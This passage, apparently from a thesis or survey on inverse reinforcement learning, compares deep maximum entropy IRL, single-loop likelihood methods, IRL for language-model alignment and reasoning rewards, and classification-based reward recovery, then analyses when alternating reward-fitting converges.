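Coding the presence of stripes as 10 instead of 1 makes their effect on the reward 100 times as large after one step but doesn't change the full fit. Like the full fit, LEARCH's linear update avoids this dependence on scale by multiplying the gradient by an inverse matrix. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained with AdaGrad, which divides each weight's update by the size of its past gradients and so would reduce the factor of 100 to about 10.

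The better choice also depends on how long the forward solve takes. If solving the MDP takes an hour and updating the network takes a second, one step per solve is inefficient. But g describes only the current policy, and the more a long fit changes the rewards, the less g applies to the resulting policy. Taking ten or a hundred steps per solve is a possible compromise.

### Objectworld and Binaryworld

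Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their network with GPIRL, the linear maximum entropy method, and Choi and Kim's Bayesian method, which learns conjunctions of features. The expert followed the optimal policy but took 30% of its actions at random. They scored each method by its lost return, as in the original GPIRL tests.

On Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL, whether the features were continuous distances or binary. Wulfmeier and colleagues plot the losses without tabulating them or setting a threshold for success, so the paper gives no exact number of demonstrations that each method needed. In their reward maps for this benchmark, which use 64 demonstrations and two colours, both nonlinear methods come close to the true map, but the linear one doesn't.

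The order reversed on Binaryworld, where the reward depends on the number of blue cells in a neighbourhood. Of the reward maps learned from 128 demonstrations, only the network's is accurate. The Bayesian method also did poorly because, according to Wulfmeier and colleagues, it would need 512 conjunctions, one for each colour pattern. Only patterns with exactly four or five blue cells have a nonzero reward, so 252 would be enough, but that is still far more than the 4 the method found in Choi and Kim's own test.

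The same study tested whether a network can learn the reward without designed features. The input for each cell was only the object or colour there, and the first two of five layers used 3×3 filters, so each reward could depend on a 5×5 neighbourhood. This version needed more demonstrations, but its accuracy approached that of the version with designed features. It couldn't have done better, because those features defined the true reward. Learning features could help more on a real robot, where nobody knows the right ones.

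Wulfmeier and colleagues consider the need for extra data unimportant for robots that collect their own. That is plausible for a car that records its driver every day, but less so for a robot that learns from a surgeon's demonstrations. All their maps were also synthetic, and the one benchmark with a stated size had at most about a thousand states.

### Solving the MDP only partly

Every update in the 2015 method requires a full forward solve. This is practical on a 32×32 grid with five actions and at most five successors per action, where one round of value iteration takes about 25,600 multiplications. But a walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, and finding its best policy for a single candidate reward is a reinforcement learning problem in itself. Repeating that for every update soon becomes impractical.

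*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* removes the inner loop. Each iteration improves the policy once under the current reward, by setting π(s, a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q comes from the previous policy and includes a bonus for randomness. It then samples one run from the new policy and one from the expert, and moves the reward's weights by

Δθ = α [Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) on the expert's run − Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) on the policy's run].

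This is a sampled version of Jᵀg. It is biased because the policy isn't yet optimal for the current reward, so the proof has to show that the policy stays close to optimal as the reward changes. Each policy improvement shrinks the error in Q by a factor of γ, while each reward update adds an error proportional to the change in the weights. With γ = 0.9, the accumulated error levels off at no more than ten times what one update adds, so it stays small if the reward steps are small.

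With K iterations and a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared length of the likelihood gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K. Getting this average below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, each with one policy update and one reward update. Because the rate is for the squared length, halving the bound on the length itself takes 16 times as many iterations.

The theorem makes two explicit assumptions. First, under any policy, the influence of the agent's starting state must decay at a geometric rate. A task that ends in a goal state meets this condition only if the agent starts again after reaching the goal. Second, the reward's derivatives with respect to its weights must be bounded and change smoothly. Rectified linear units break this condition because their slope jumps at zero. The analysed algorithm also computes Q exactly, while the practical version estimates it with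 a few steps of a standard reinforcement learning method.

Even when the assumptions hold, a stationary point only has Jᵀg close to zero, and the difference in visits, g, can still be large. The most likely linear reward in Vroman's AND environment is stationary in this sense, although its policy goes down only about a quarter of the time. More flexible rewards can also have this problem. If all the weights of a two-layer network with smooth, zero-centred units are zero, the reward is zero everywhere and the gradient with respect to every weight is zero, whatever the expert did. Random starting weights avoid this point, but the theorem doesn't exclude others where the policy is wrong.

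### Simulated robots and a disabled ant

The experiments used five simulated robots and a single expert run for each. The learned reward depended either on the state alone or on the state and action. GAIL, one of the baselines, trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's and rewards the policy for behavior the classifier labels as the expert's. Another baseline, f-IRL, learns a reward that makes the policy visit the same states as the expert. The scores are averages over six random seeds.

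| Robot | GAIL | f-IRL | Single loop, state | Single loop, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Copying the expert's actions directly scored below 800 on every robot. On each of the five robots, the better of the two single-loop versions beats f-IRL, but by less than 3% on four of them, and neither version wins on all five. The advantage over f-IRL is modest, though f-IRL has no convergence guarantee.

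A transfer test is closer to the purpose of IRL. The learner inferred a state reward from a demonstration of a four-legged robot running, then used it to train a disabled version of the robot. The resulting policy scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, and reached more than half the score of a policy trained on the true reward, which was 320. Running IRL again on the disabled robot with the same demonstration worked better than transferring the reward, scoring 222.

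*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* addresses the gaps in the guarantee. (It describes the 2022 result as limited to linear rewards, although that theorem covers smooth nonlinear ones.) Its algorithm updates a neural estimate of Q once per iteration, and the analysis includes the error of that estimate. It also shows that stationary points are global maxima of the likelihood for very wide two-layer networks, because these networks are nearly linear and so make the objective almost concave. The drawback is an iteration bound of order 1/ε⁸, under which halving ε takes 256 times as many iterations.

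This result has limited practical meaning because it becomes exact only as the width goes to infinity, whereas the experiments used layers of 64 units. The stated number of demonstrations also falls to zero as the network widens. No method can learn a reward from no data, so the limit probably describes networks whose rewards barely vary. The analysis divides the output by the width, which would have that effect.

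### Language models as the policy

In recent work the agent is often a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a demonstration is a good response. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to use such data, trains the model to copy the actions in these responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes the IRL alternative as a contest in which the reward is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses, while the model is trained to produce responses that resemble the demonstrations.

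Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, adapted the maximum likelihood approach to this setting. The model's policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r), where π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. The gradient is again a difference, between the average of ∇r over demonstrations and over the model's own responses. In practice, they pair each demonstration y with a generated response y′ and train the reward network to minimise

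−log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The gradient of this loss contains the same difference, scaled by 1 − σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so pairs that the reward already separates well contribute less to it. The algorithm minimises the loss in each round instead of taking one gradient step, which makes it more like Modular IRL's fitting step. This choice makes sense when each forward solve is a reinforcement learning run on a language model.

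One experiment trained a summariser with 1 billion parameters on 10,000 summaries from a model with 6.9 billion. A GPT-4 model preferred the small model's summaries to the large one's 24% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after IRL. The large model had been trained on human preference data, although the paper's subtitle refers to alignment without explicit human preferences.

A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of conversations. After two rounds, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. Zeng and colleagues also tested the learned reward on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Its accuracy averaged 69.8%, up from 55.9% for the starting model, but its accuracy on safety fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about chance. A reward trained to recognise demonstrations learns whatever distinguishes them from the model's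 own text, which may have little to do with safety.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A network can also pick up superficial differences in style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this when learning a reward for chains of reasoning. Their positive examples include the model's own chains that reach the expert's answer, and their negative examples include expert chains with errors inserted. They alternate between training a network that scores tokens and updating the language model.

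They tested three models on three sets of questions and varied how often the network gave a score. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Score at the end | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

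Fanconi and colleagues report that their method beats fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset when they choose the best variant for each. The variant that scores only at the end also beats fine-tuning in 7 of 9, so the choice of variant doesn't explain the result. Outside GSM8K, however, the gains are at most 2.5 points, with uncertainties of about 2 points on each score. The method also has more information than demonstrations of behaviour alone would provide, because on mathematics problems, checking whether a chain reaches the expert's answer amounts to checking whether it is correct.

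Scoring every token gives the most detailed reward but the least stable training, because each misjudged token affects the policy update. The scores still help locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the steepest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, which was 24 to 48 percentage points above chance.

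*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also trains a policy and a critic against each other, but its critic reasons in text before deciding which answer is the expert's. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for every token, and recovers this reward from the fine-tuned model's probabilities. A policy alone does not determine the value function, so the method removes it by potential shaping.

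### Eight named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much smaller reward function. It describes a response by eight features, including length, topic, helpfulness and harmlessness, and adds their squares and pairwise products, for 44 terms in total. A logistic classifier on these terms separates demonstrations from the model's responses, and the logarithm of its output is the reward. The products let the reward represent the kind of interaction that a linear reward can't represent in the AND environment, and a person can inspect each term's coefficient.

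They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Another language model compared its responses with the original model's. Excluding ties, supervised fine-tuning won 79.0% of comparisons, and fine-tuning followed by training on the learned reward won 85.8%. Replacing the learned reward with the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the second figure to 73.8%, so the demonstrations were informative about how to weigh the features.

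Without fine-tuning first, the learned reward reached only 72.1%. But with 500 demonstrations, it won 64.6% from the same starting point, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning. Wiliński and colleagues obtained the helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a separate 27-billion-parameter model. Readers can see how much these scores count towards the reward, but not how that model produced them.

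## Recovering rewards by classification and regression without a reward loop

Deep maximum entropy IRL has to solve the MDP, at least partly, each time it changes the reward. Other methods never solve the MDP for a candidate reward. They estimate the expert's policy with a classifier, then use a formula to turn that policy into a reward or into labels for a regression.

Economists recovered rewards without a reward loop before machine learning researchers did. Economists study sequences of choices, such as when to replace a bus engine, with a model very close to maximum entropy IRL. John Rust's method of the 1980s solves the whole decision problem for every candidate reward. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by using the observed frequencies of people's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that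 Rust's method and maximum entropy IRL are equivalent when the reward is linear.

### From action probabilities to a reward

The formula assumes that the expert follows a Boltzmann policy with the soft value of the maximum entropy model, written here for any β:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)).

The same sum is the denominator of the Boltzmann policy, so taking logarithms gives

log π(s, a) = β[Q(s, a) − V(s)].

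The probability of an action therefore reveals how far its return falls below the soft value of the state. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)
= (1/β) log π(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

This is the formula by which *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the rewards that explain a policy, with λ = 1/β.

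In the two-exit example, the formula gives in one calculation the answer that Modular IRL approached over several iterations. The expert chooses A with probability 0.8 and β = 2, so the returns of the two choices differ by (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2)/2 = 0.693. The exit rewards come one step later and γ = 0.9, so they differ by 0.693/0.9 = (ln 4)/1.8 = 0.77.

Vroman's model can be inverted too. The average return in her model equals the soft value minus H(s)/β, where H(s) = −Σₐ π(s, a) log π(s, a) is the entropy of the policy in state s. H(s) can be computed directly from a classifier's probabilities.

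The calculation was short because each exit ends the run, so an exit's value equals its reward. In a longer task, the learner doesn't know the values of the next states and has to find them.

### Reading a classifier's scores as returns

Many classifiers give each possible action a score and predict the action with the highest one. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, treat these scores as returns. Their method, CSI, has three steps:

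1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions to get a score q(s, a).
2. For each recorded move from s to s′ under action a, compute the label q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′).
3. Fit a regression from the features of states and actions to these labels.

The maximum replaces the soft value because CSI assumes that the expert always takes the best action. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that for a given q, each label is an unbiased estimate of the reward that q implies. The regression averages over the random next states, so the learner doesn't need the transition probabilities. (Arora and Doshi describe CSI's regression as a way to estimate those probabilities, but its developers say that it provides the reward.)

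Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the reward that CSI computes. This doesn't prove that the reward is right, because the expert is also optimal under a constant reward. In tests on a highway simulator and on mountain car, a standard control problem, CSI compared well with existing methods. When the data contained only the expert's actions, CSI needed heuristics. Without them, the regression has labels only for actions the expert chose, and there is no evidence that other actions have lower rewards.

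The labels also depend on properties of the scores that the classification doesn't determine. Suppose an expert walks right along a corridor, and the third move ends the run. A classifier might score "right" as 1 in all three states. With γ = 0.9, the labels are then 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Scores of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 can predict the same actions, but their labels are 0, 0 and 1, which describes someone who only wants to reach the end. (This example isn't from either paper.)

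Piot and colleagues' algorithm, RCAL, favours the second set of scores. It adds the average absolute value of the labels to the classifier's objective, which favours classifiers that imply few or small rewards among those that fit the expert about equally well. The extra term can use recorded moves from any source, including bad moves, because it depends only on examples of how the environment responds.

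RCAL minimises this objective by boosting, much as MMPBoost and LEARCH do, with a classification tree in each round. One part of the functional gradient raises the scores of the expert's actions relative to their closest competitors, and the other part shrinks the implied rewards. If a move's implied reward is positive, for instance, the second part lowers the score of that move and raises the best score in the next state. The objective isn't convex, so the search may end in a local minimum.

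The penalty helps only if the true reward is sparse. Piot and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which plain classification worked well when rewards were frequent, but IRL worked better when rewards were rare and the agent had to plan further ahead.

An earlier method ties the scores to the reward more tightly. SCIRL, which Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, assumes a linear reward w·φ(s). The return of taking action a in state s and then following the expert is also linear in w:

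Q(s, a) = w·F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the features. SCIRL estimates F once from the data and gives it to a linear classifier as input. The weights that best predict the expert's actions are then the weights of the reward, so SCIRL needs no separate regression.

In the two-exit example, with one indicator feature per exit, choosing A adds 0.9 to the total of A's feature. If the classifier uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, the weights must satisfy 2 × 0.9 × (w_A − w_B) = ln 4, so they again differ by 0.77. SCIRL can't represent the reward in Vroman's AND environment from the features red and striped. CSI can use any score-based classifier and any regression, so it doesn't have this restriction.

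### Choosing a normalisation

Any function V in the formula yields a reward that explains the policy, so a method has to add a condition that selects one. CSI leaves the choice to whatever scores its classifier produces. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, make it explicit. The user picks a reference policy π₀, and its average reward must be zero in every state:

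Σₐ π₀(s, a) r(s, a) = 0.

The reference policy can choose all actions equally often, always choose one action, or copy the expert. The next table gives the resulting rewards in the two-exit example. Each exit allows only one action, so the condition sets the exits' rewards to zero and moves the whole reward to the choice between them.

| Reference policy | Reward for choosing A | Reward for choosing B |
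|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Always B | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | −0.69 |
| The expert's policy | 0.14 | −0.55 |

All four rewards lead to the same behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that they also give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment stays the same. In every row, always choosing A is worth 0.69 more than always choosing B. For such comparisons, a learner can skip the normalisation and use (1/β) log π as the reward.

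The rewards stop leading to the same choice when the environment changes. Suppose a new map lets the agent skip both exits and collect 0.3 instead. An agent that maximises reward would still choose exit A under the first two rewards in the table, but would take the 0.3 under the other two.

All four rewards fail if someone swaps the exits. They depend on the agent's movement, such as turning left, so it would still turn left 80% of the time, which would now take it to B. A reward that depends on which exit the agent reaches, with the same difference of 0.77, would make it turn right.

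Van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs the true reward when the transitions or the discount factor change. Their method recovers it only if it satisfies the condition they impose. Economists can sometimes justify assuming this, because a customer who buys nothing plausibly gets a reward of zero. For a robot crossing rough ground, it is hard to name an action worth zero everywhere. The revised version, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, allows a broader class of conditions, but the user still has to choose one.

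### One classification, then repeated regressions

Averaging the reward formula over the reference policy and setting the result to zero gives an equation for the missing values:

V(s) = Σₐ π₀(s, a) [−(1/β) log π(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)].

This is the usual equation for the value of a fixed policy, π₀. The reward for each action is −(1/β) log π(s, a), so actions the expert rarely takes have the highest reward. The equation is linear in V and has exactly one bounded solution.

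If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can solve the equation by regression. Let w(s, a) be the estimated value of the next state, starting at zero, and set β = 1. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives estimated probabilities π̂(s, a).
2. For each recorded move from s to s′ under action a, compute the label Σₐ′ π₀(s′, a′) [γw(s′, a′) − log π̂(s′, a′)].
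3. Fit a regression from (s, a) to the labels, and replace w with the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of K times, then compute the reward as log π̂(s, a) + V̂(s) − γw(s, a), where V̂(s) is the sum in step 2 evaluated at s.

(The paper's main theorem omits the γ before w in the reward, but its algorithm includes it.)

The user can choose any classifier that outputs probabilities and any regression method, as in Modular IRL. The algorithm still contains a loop, but it does not test candidate rewards there. The classifier already accounts for the behaviour, and the regressions only split each return into immediate and later reward.

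Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With 10,000 recorded moves, a reasonable target is to reduce the starting error to 1%, which is about the size of the statistical error. That takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 152 at γ = 0.97, the value in the paper's experiments. "A few regressions" is therefore optimistic for long-horizon tasks, although each is an ordinary supervised problem.

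### How classification errors reach the reward

Van der Laan and colleagues bound the error of w after K rounds by

ν/(1 − γ) + γᴷe₀ + Σₖ γᴷ⁻ᵏηₖ,

where ν is the error in the estimated log probabilities, e₀ is the starting error, and ηₖ is the error of the k-th regression. At γ = 0.97, 1/(1 − γ) is 33, so an error of 0.1 in the log probabilities can become an error of 3.3 in the values. This is the worst case, in which the errors all point the same way and add up along a run.

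The bound measures errors at the states and actions that the reference policy π₀ would visit, but the classifier learns from those that the expert visited. The theory therefore includes the largest ratio of π₀'s visit frequency to the expert's. If π₀ picks each of four actions a quarter of the time and the expert picks one of them 0.1% of the time, that ratio is 250 even in a state that both visit equally often. Errors can then be up to about 16 times (√250) as large as they appear in the data. If the expert never visits a state that π₀ reaches, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

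Using the expert's own policy as π₀ gives the best coverage and mostly avoids this problem. But the expert's average reward is then zero in every state, including the goal, so the reward can't show that some states are better than others. This probably makes it the least useful normalisation on a new map.

With normalisation by a single reference action, the argument has a different gap. Getting from the error in values to the error in rewards also requires the inverse ratio to be bounded, but this ratio is infinite for every action that π₀ never takes. Measuring errors by their maximum instead of their average would avoid this, but would require accuracy everywhere.

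Small errors in probabilities near zero cause large errors in the reward, even in states with plenty of data. In the two-exit example, changing the estimated probability of B from 20% to 19% raises the reward difference from 0.77 to 0.81. Changing it from 1% to 0.1%, a slightly smaller absolute error, raises the difference from 2.55 to 3.84. Classifiers rarely get such small probabilities right, and a user who only checks how often the predicted action is correct won't notice the error.

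As in Modular IRL, the reward difference has no finite value if all ten demonstrations took A. Adding one imaginary demonstration of each choice makes it 1.33, while setting a minimum probability of 1% makes it 2.55.

The paper's theory assumes that log probabilities are bounded, which amounts to assuming a minimum probability. The factor that converts the classifier's error into the error in log probabilities grows quickly as this minimum falls, and is about 140 million for a minimum of 1%. The theorem describes how errors shrink with more data, but it is not useful for estimating how much data a user needs.

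Two other assumptions are demanding. The regression's hypothesis class must contain the exact target of every round, for any classifier and any earlier estimate. The proof also assumes that the classifier uses half of the data and each regression uses a separate share of the rest. With 10,000 moves and 152 rounds, each regression would get 32 examples. In practice a user would reuse the data, which the proof doesn't cover.

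A final regression from features to rewards can average out errors that vary at random between states, but not errors common to states that share a feature. For example, an expert who avoids puddles leaves few examples of what to do in them, so the labels for puddles are all unreliable. In related work, *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) develops a correction for bias in quantities that depend on the recovered reward.

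### Three small grids

Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL on three grids, averaging over 100 runs. The baseline fitted a linear reward by gradient ascent, with a forward solve at every step. In the next table, "error" is measured on differences in return between actions in the same state, and "best action" is the share of states where the learner's preferred action matches the expert's.

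| Grid and true reward | Method | Error | Correlation | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, linear | Maximum entropy | 0.17 | 0.996 | 100% |
| 4×4, linear | Classification | 0.13 | 0.992 | 100% |
| 8×8, linear | Maximum entropy | 0.27 | 0.981 | 86% |
| 8×8, linear | Classification | 0.017 | 0.999 | 93% |
| 8×8, nonlinear | Maximum entropy | 0.83 | 0.561 | 50% |
| 8×8, nonlinear | Classification | 0.23 | 0.980 | 90% |

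The paper's text gives different numbers from its table. For the nonlinear reward, the text reports a correlation of 0.73 for classification and 0.83 for the baseline, which would reverse the table's ranking of the two methods by correlation.

Even if the table is right, the experiment tests little of the method. Both learners knew the true transition probabilities, so the new method solved its equation directly, without the repeated regressions. The error measure also ignores the normalisation. By the formula above, the difference in return between two actions is the difference between their log probabilities, so the table mainly shows that a neural network can learn the expert's policy on a small grid.

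The large gap on the nonlinear reward probably also arose because the baseline could fit only linear rewards. A comparison with deep maximum entropy IRL would have shown whether the loop itself was a disadvantage.

### What the loop adds

Methods with a reward loop require the reward to be a function of the state's features while they fit it to the expert's behaviour. In the AND environment, where only states that are both red and striped give a reward, most of the information about the reward comes from this requirement, because the expert has a choice only in the starting state S0. With β = 2 and the 10% slips, the expert goes down from S0 76% of the time.

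Normalising with a uniform reference policy gives a reward of 0.85 for going down from S0, −0.28 for each of the other three actions there, and 0 in all the other states, because they offer only one action. This reward explains the expert perfectly, but it gives the red striped state nothing. (These figures are a calculation, not a result from the paper.)

A regression on the state features can't fix this. If it weights all actions equally, the labels in S0 average zero, so the fitted reward is zero everywhere. If it weights actions by how often the expert takes them, the labels in S0 average 0.58. Assuming S0 is plain, the regression then gives plain states a positive reward and all others zero, which makes the left route the most attractive. Van der Laan and colleagues don't propose this regression, since their reward is a function of the state and the action. But someone who wants to know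 what the expert values, or to use the reward on another map, needs a reward that depends only on the state features.

The failure would also go unnoticed, because no forward solve follows the regression. In Modular IRL, the next iteration would start to correct the failure.

A policy can also be harder to learn than the reward it optimizes. The reward for crossing a patch of mud depends on the mud, but whether to turn left or right there depends on where the goal is and on the terrain in between. A classifier given only the features of the current cell can't predict the turn. LEARCH can learn the reward from the same features because its planner uses the rewards to find the route.

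Some methods keep the structured reward and still avoid most forward solves. In the approach that Sanghvi and colleagues trace to Hotz and Miller, the learner estimates the expert's policy, then computes the expected future visits to every state under that policy once. With those visits fixed, returns are linear in the reward values, so the learner can adjust a reward function's parameters by gradient ascent on the likelihood, using only matrix multiplications to update the returns.

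The result is approximate because the returns come from the estimated policy instead of the one the current reward implies. An extension by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002) recomputes the visits under the newly learned policy and fits the reward again. Repeating this leads to the same solution as Rust's method if the first policy estimate is close enough to the optimal policy.

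## When the alternation converges, and to what

Repeating Hotz and Miller's calculation converges to a known solution if it starts close enough. Nobody has proved a comparable result for Modular IRL, and Vroman's first theorem doesn't cover the fitting step. For some regressors, though, a short calculation shows where the alternation can stop.

### One update rule for several methods

Let h be the list of current rewards, with one entry per state, and let g list the derivatives of the log-likelihood L with respect to these rewards. Let S be the fitting step, which turns a list of labels into the regressor's fitted values. One iteration of Modular IRL is then

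h ← S(h + αg).

LEARCH and deep maximum entropy IRL fit only the correction and add it to what they already have:

h ← h + αSg.

For LEARCH, h is the log cost and g is the planned path's visit counts minus the expert's. For deep maximum entropy IRL, S is approximately the matrix ηJJᵀ, which spreads a change at one state to states the network treats as similar.

If S is a fixed matrix, we can solve for the end point of each rule. S is fixed for least squares and for Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel, but not for trees, because the labels determine which tests a tree uses. The results below are calculations that don't appear in the thesis, except where a source is named.

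### Least squares follows the likelihood

Let Φ be a matrix with one row of features per state, so that a linear reward is h = Φw. If no feature is redundant, the least-squares fit to a list of labels y is

Sy = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy.

This is a projection: it finds the closest linear function to the labels and leaves a function that is already linear unchanged. Fitting h + αg therefore returns h plus the fit to αg. In terms of the weights, the iteration is

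w ← w + α(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg.

By the chain rule, Φᵀg is the gradient of L with respect to the weights, which is the direction MLIRL follows. The matrix in front rescales this gradient without reversing it. For small α, the likelihood rises by about α‖Sg‖², which is positive unless Φᵀg is zero. MLIRL would also stop where Φᵀg is zero, so the two algorithms have the same possible end points.

In Vroman's first experiment, Modular IRL took steps a quarter as long as MLIRL's. Vroman set α to 0.1 for both, but each feature marks a block of four states, and Modular IRL changes a block's reward by α times the average gradient of its states, while MLIRL uses the sum. The difference in step length didn't affect the outcome, since both had 1,000 iterations and reached optimal performance.

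How small α has to be depends on how sharply the likelihood curves. If g never changes by more than M times the change in h, then any α below 2/M raises the likelihood. In the two-exit example, where 8 of 10 demonstrations take exit A, M is 16.2 and the limit is 0.12. The limit of about 0.19 given earlier applies only near the solution, because the likelihood curves more sharply where the algorithm starts, with the two exits equally probable.

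A safe step size doesn't help if the alternation converges to a bad reward. In the AND environment, the most likely linear reward is hardly better than random choice, but nothing in the alternation moves the estimate away from it.

### Trees and networks lose the usual guarantee

The standard theory of projected gradients assumes that the allowed functions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also allowed. This is true of linear functions, but not of trees of a limited size or, generally, of neural networks of a fixed size. For example, averaging a tree that tests only for red with one that tests only for stripes gives a function with up to four values, which no tree with a single test can represent.

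When the fit is a projection of the labels onto a convex set, a small change in the labels causes at most an equally small change in the fit, because such a projection never moves two points further apart. A tree's fit can change abruptly after a small change in the labels. The next table shows the best tree with one test for two nearly identical sets of labels.

| State | First labels | First tree | Second labels | Second tree |
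|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Striped only | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.755 |
| Red only | 0.51 | 0.755 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.755 | 1.00 | 0.755 |

The first tree tests for red and the second for stripes. The labels of two states change by 0.01, but the fitted rewards of those states change by about 0.5. If the next gradient pushes the labels back, the algorithm may alternate between the two trees.

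Projected gradient descent can still converge when the constraint set isn't convex. *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints* (Barber and Ha, 2017) gives conditions for this, using a measure of how far the set departs from convexity around each point. Its simplest example is the part of the plane where at least one coordinate is zero or negative. On the edge of this set, at a distance t from the corner, the measure is 1/(2t). It grows without limit towards the corner, where a tiny movement can change which edge is closest. If the set is well-behaved around the solution and the algorithm starts close enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration.

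For a tree with a fixed arrangement of tests, the allowed functions are those that are constant on each leaf, and they form a convex set. As long as the arrangement stays the same, Modular IRL does least squares with one indicator feature per leaf, and the likelihood rises for small α. That increase is guaranteed unless the tests change.

Barber and Ha's theorem doesn't apply directly. It requires the objective to curve in every direction that matters, but adding the same constant to all rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged, and any tree can represent such a change. The theorem also requires starting near the solution, which is hard to check when the reward is unknown.

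A weaker guarantee survives for any regressor. Suppose that the new function h′ fits the labels at least as well as the old one did:

‖h′ − (h + αg)‖² ≤ α²‖g‖².

The right-hand side is the squared error of the old function, since its labels differ from it by αg. Expanding the left-hand side gives gᵀ(h′ − h) ≥ ‖h′ − h‖²/(2α). With the bound M on the curvature, it follows that

L(h′) − L(h) ≥ ½(1/α − M)‖h′ − h‖².

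If α is at most 1/M and each new function fits the labels at least as well as the old one, the likelihood can't fall. The argument doesn't use convexity. A learner that always found the best tree of a given size would meet the condition on fit, because the old tree is one of the candidates. Greedy tree learners and networks trained from new random weights may violate it. Modular IRL could check the fit after each regression and keep the old function if the new one fits worse, which takes one pass over the labels and no extra forward solve.

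If α is strictly below 1/M, the changes must also shrink towards zero, since the log-likelihood can never exceed zero. The reward may still be poor at that point. The check also needs a value for M, which Vroman doesn't provide, so in practice a user would have to lower α whenever the likelihood fell.

A similar argument applies to FIRL, although its reward step is a quadratic program instead of a gradient step. For a given tree, the program finds the reward table that departs least from what the tree can express. If the next tree fits that table at least as well as the old one, the next program's solution can't depart further. FIRL doesn't guarantee such a fit, because it keeps the smallest tree that fits well enough, which may fit slightly worse than the old one.

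### Smoothing adds a hidden penalty

Many regressors don't return a function unchanged even if it is in their hypothesis class. They smooth it or shrink it towards zero. Suppose that S is a symmetric, invertible matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The alternation stops when h = S(h + αg). Multiplying both sides by S⁻¹ and rearranging gives

g = (S⁻¹ − I)h/α.

The gradient of the likelihood isn't zero there, so the end point isn't a maximum of the likelihood. The equation is the condition for a stationary point of

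L(h) − (1/2α) hᵀ(S⁻¹ − I)h.

The regressor implicitly adds a penalty to the objective, and the penalty's strength depends on the step size α. Each iteration of Modular IRL is a proximal gradient step on this penalised objective. This standard method takes a gradient step on one part of the objective and then handles the other part exactly. For α up to 1/M, no iteration lowers the penalised objective.

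For a Gaussian process with kernel matrix K and noise variance σ², the fitted values are K(K + σ²I)⁻¹ times the labels. Then S⁻¹ − I = σ²K⁻¹, and the penalty is

(σ²/2α) hᵀK⁻¹h.

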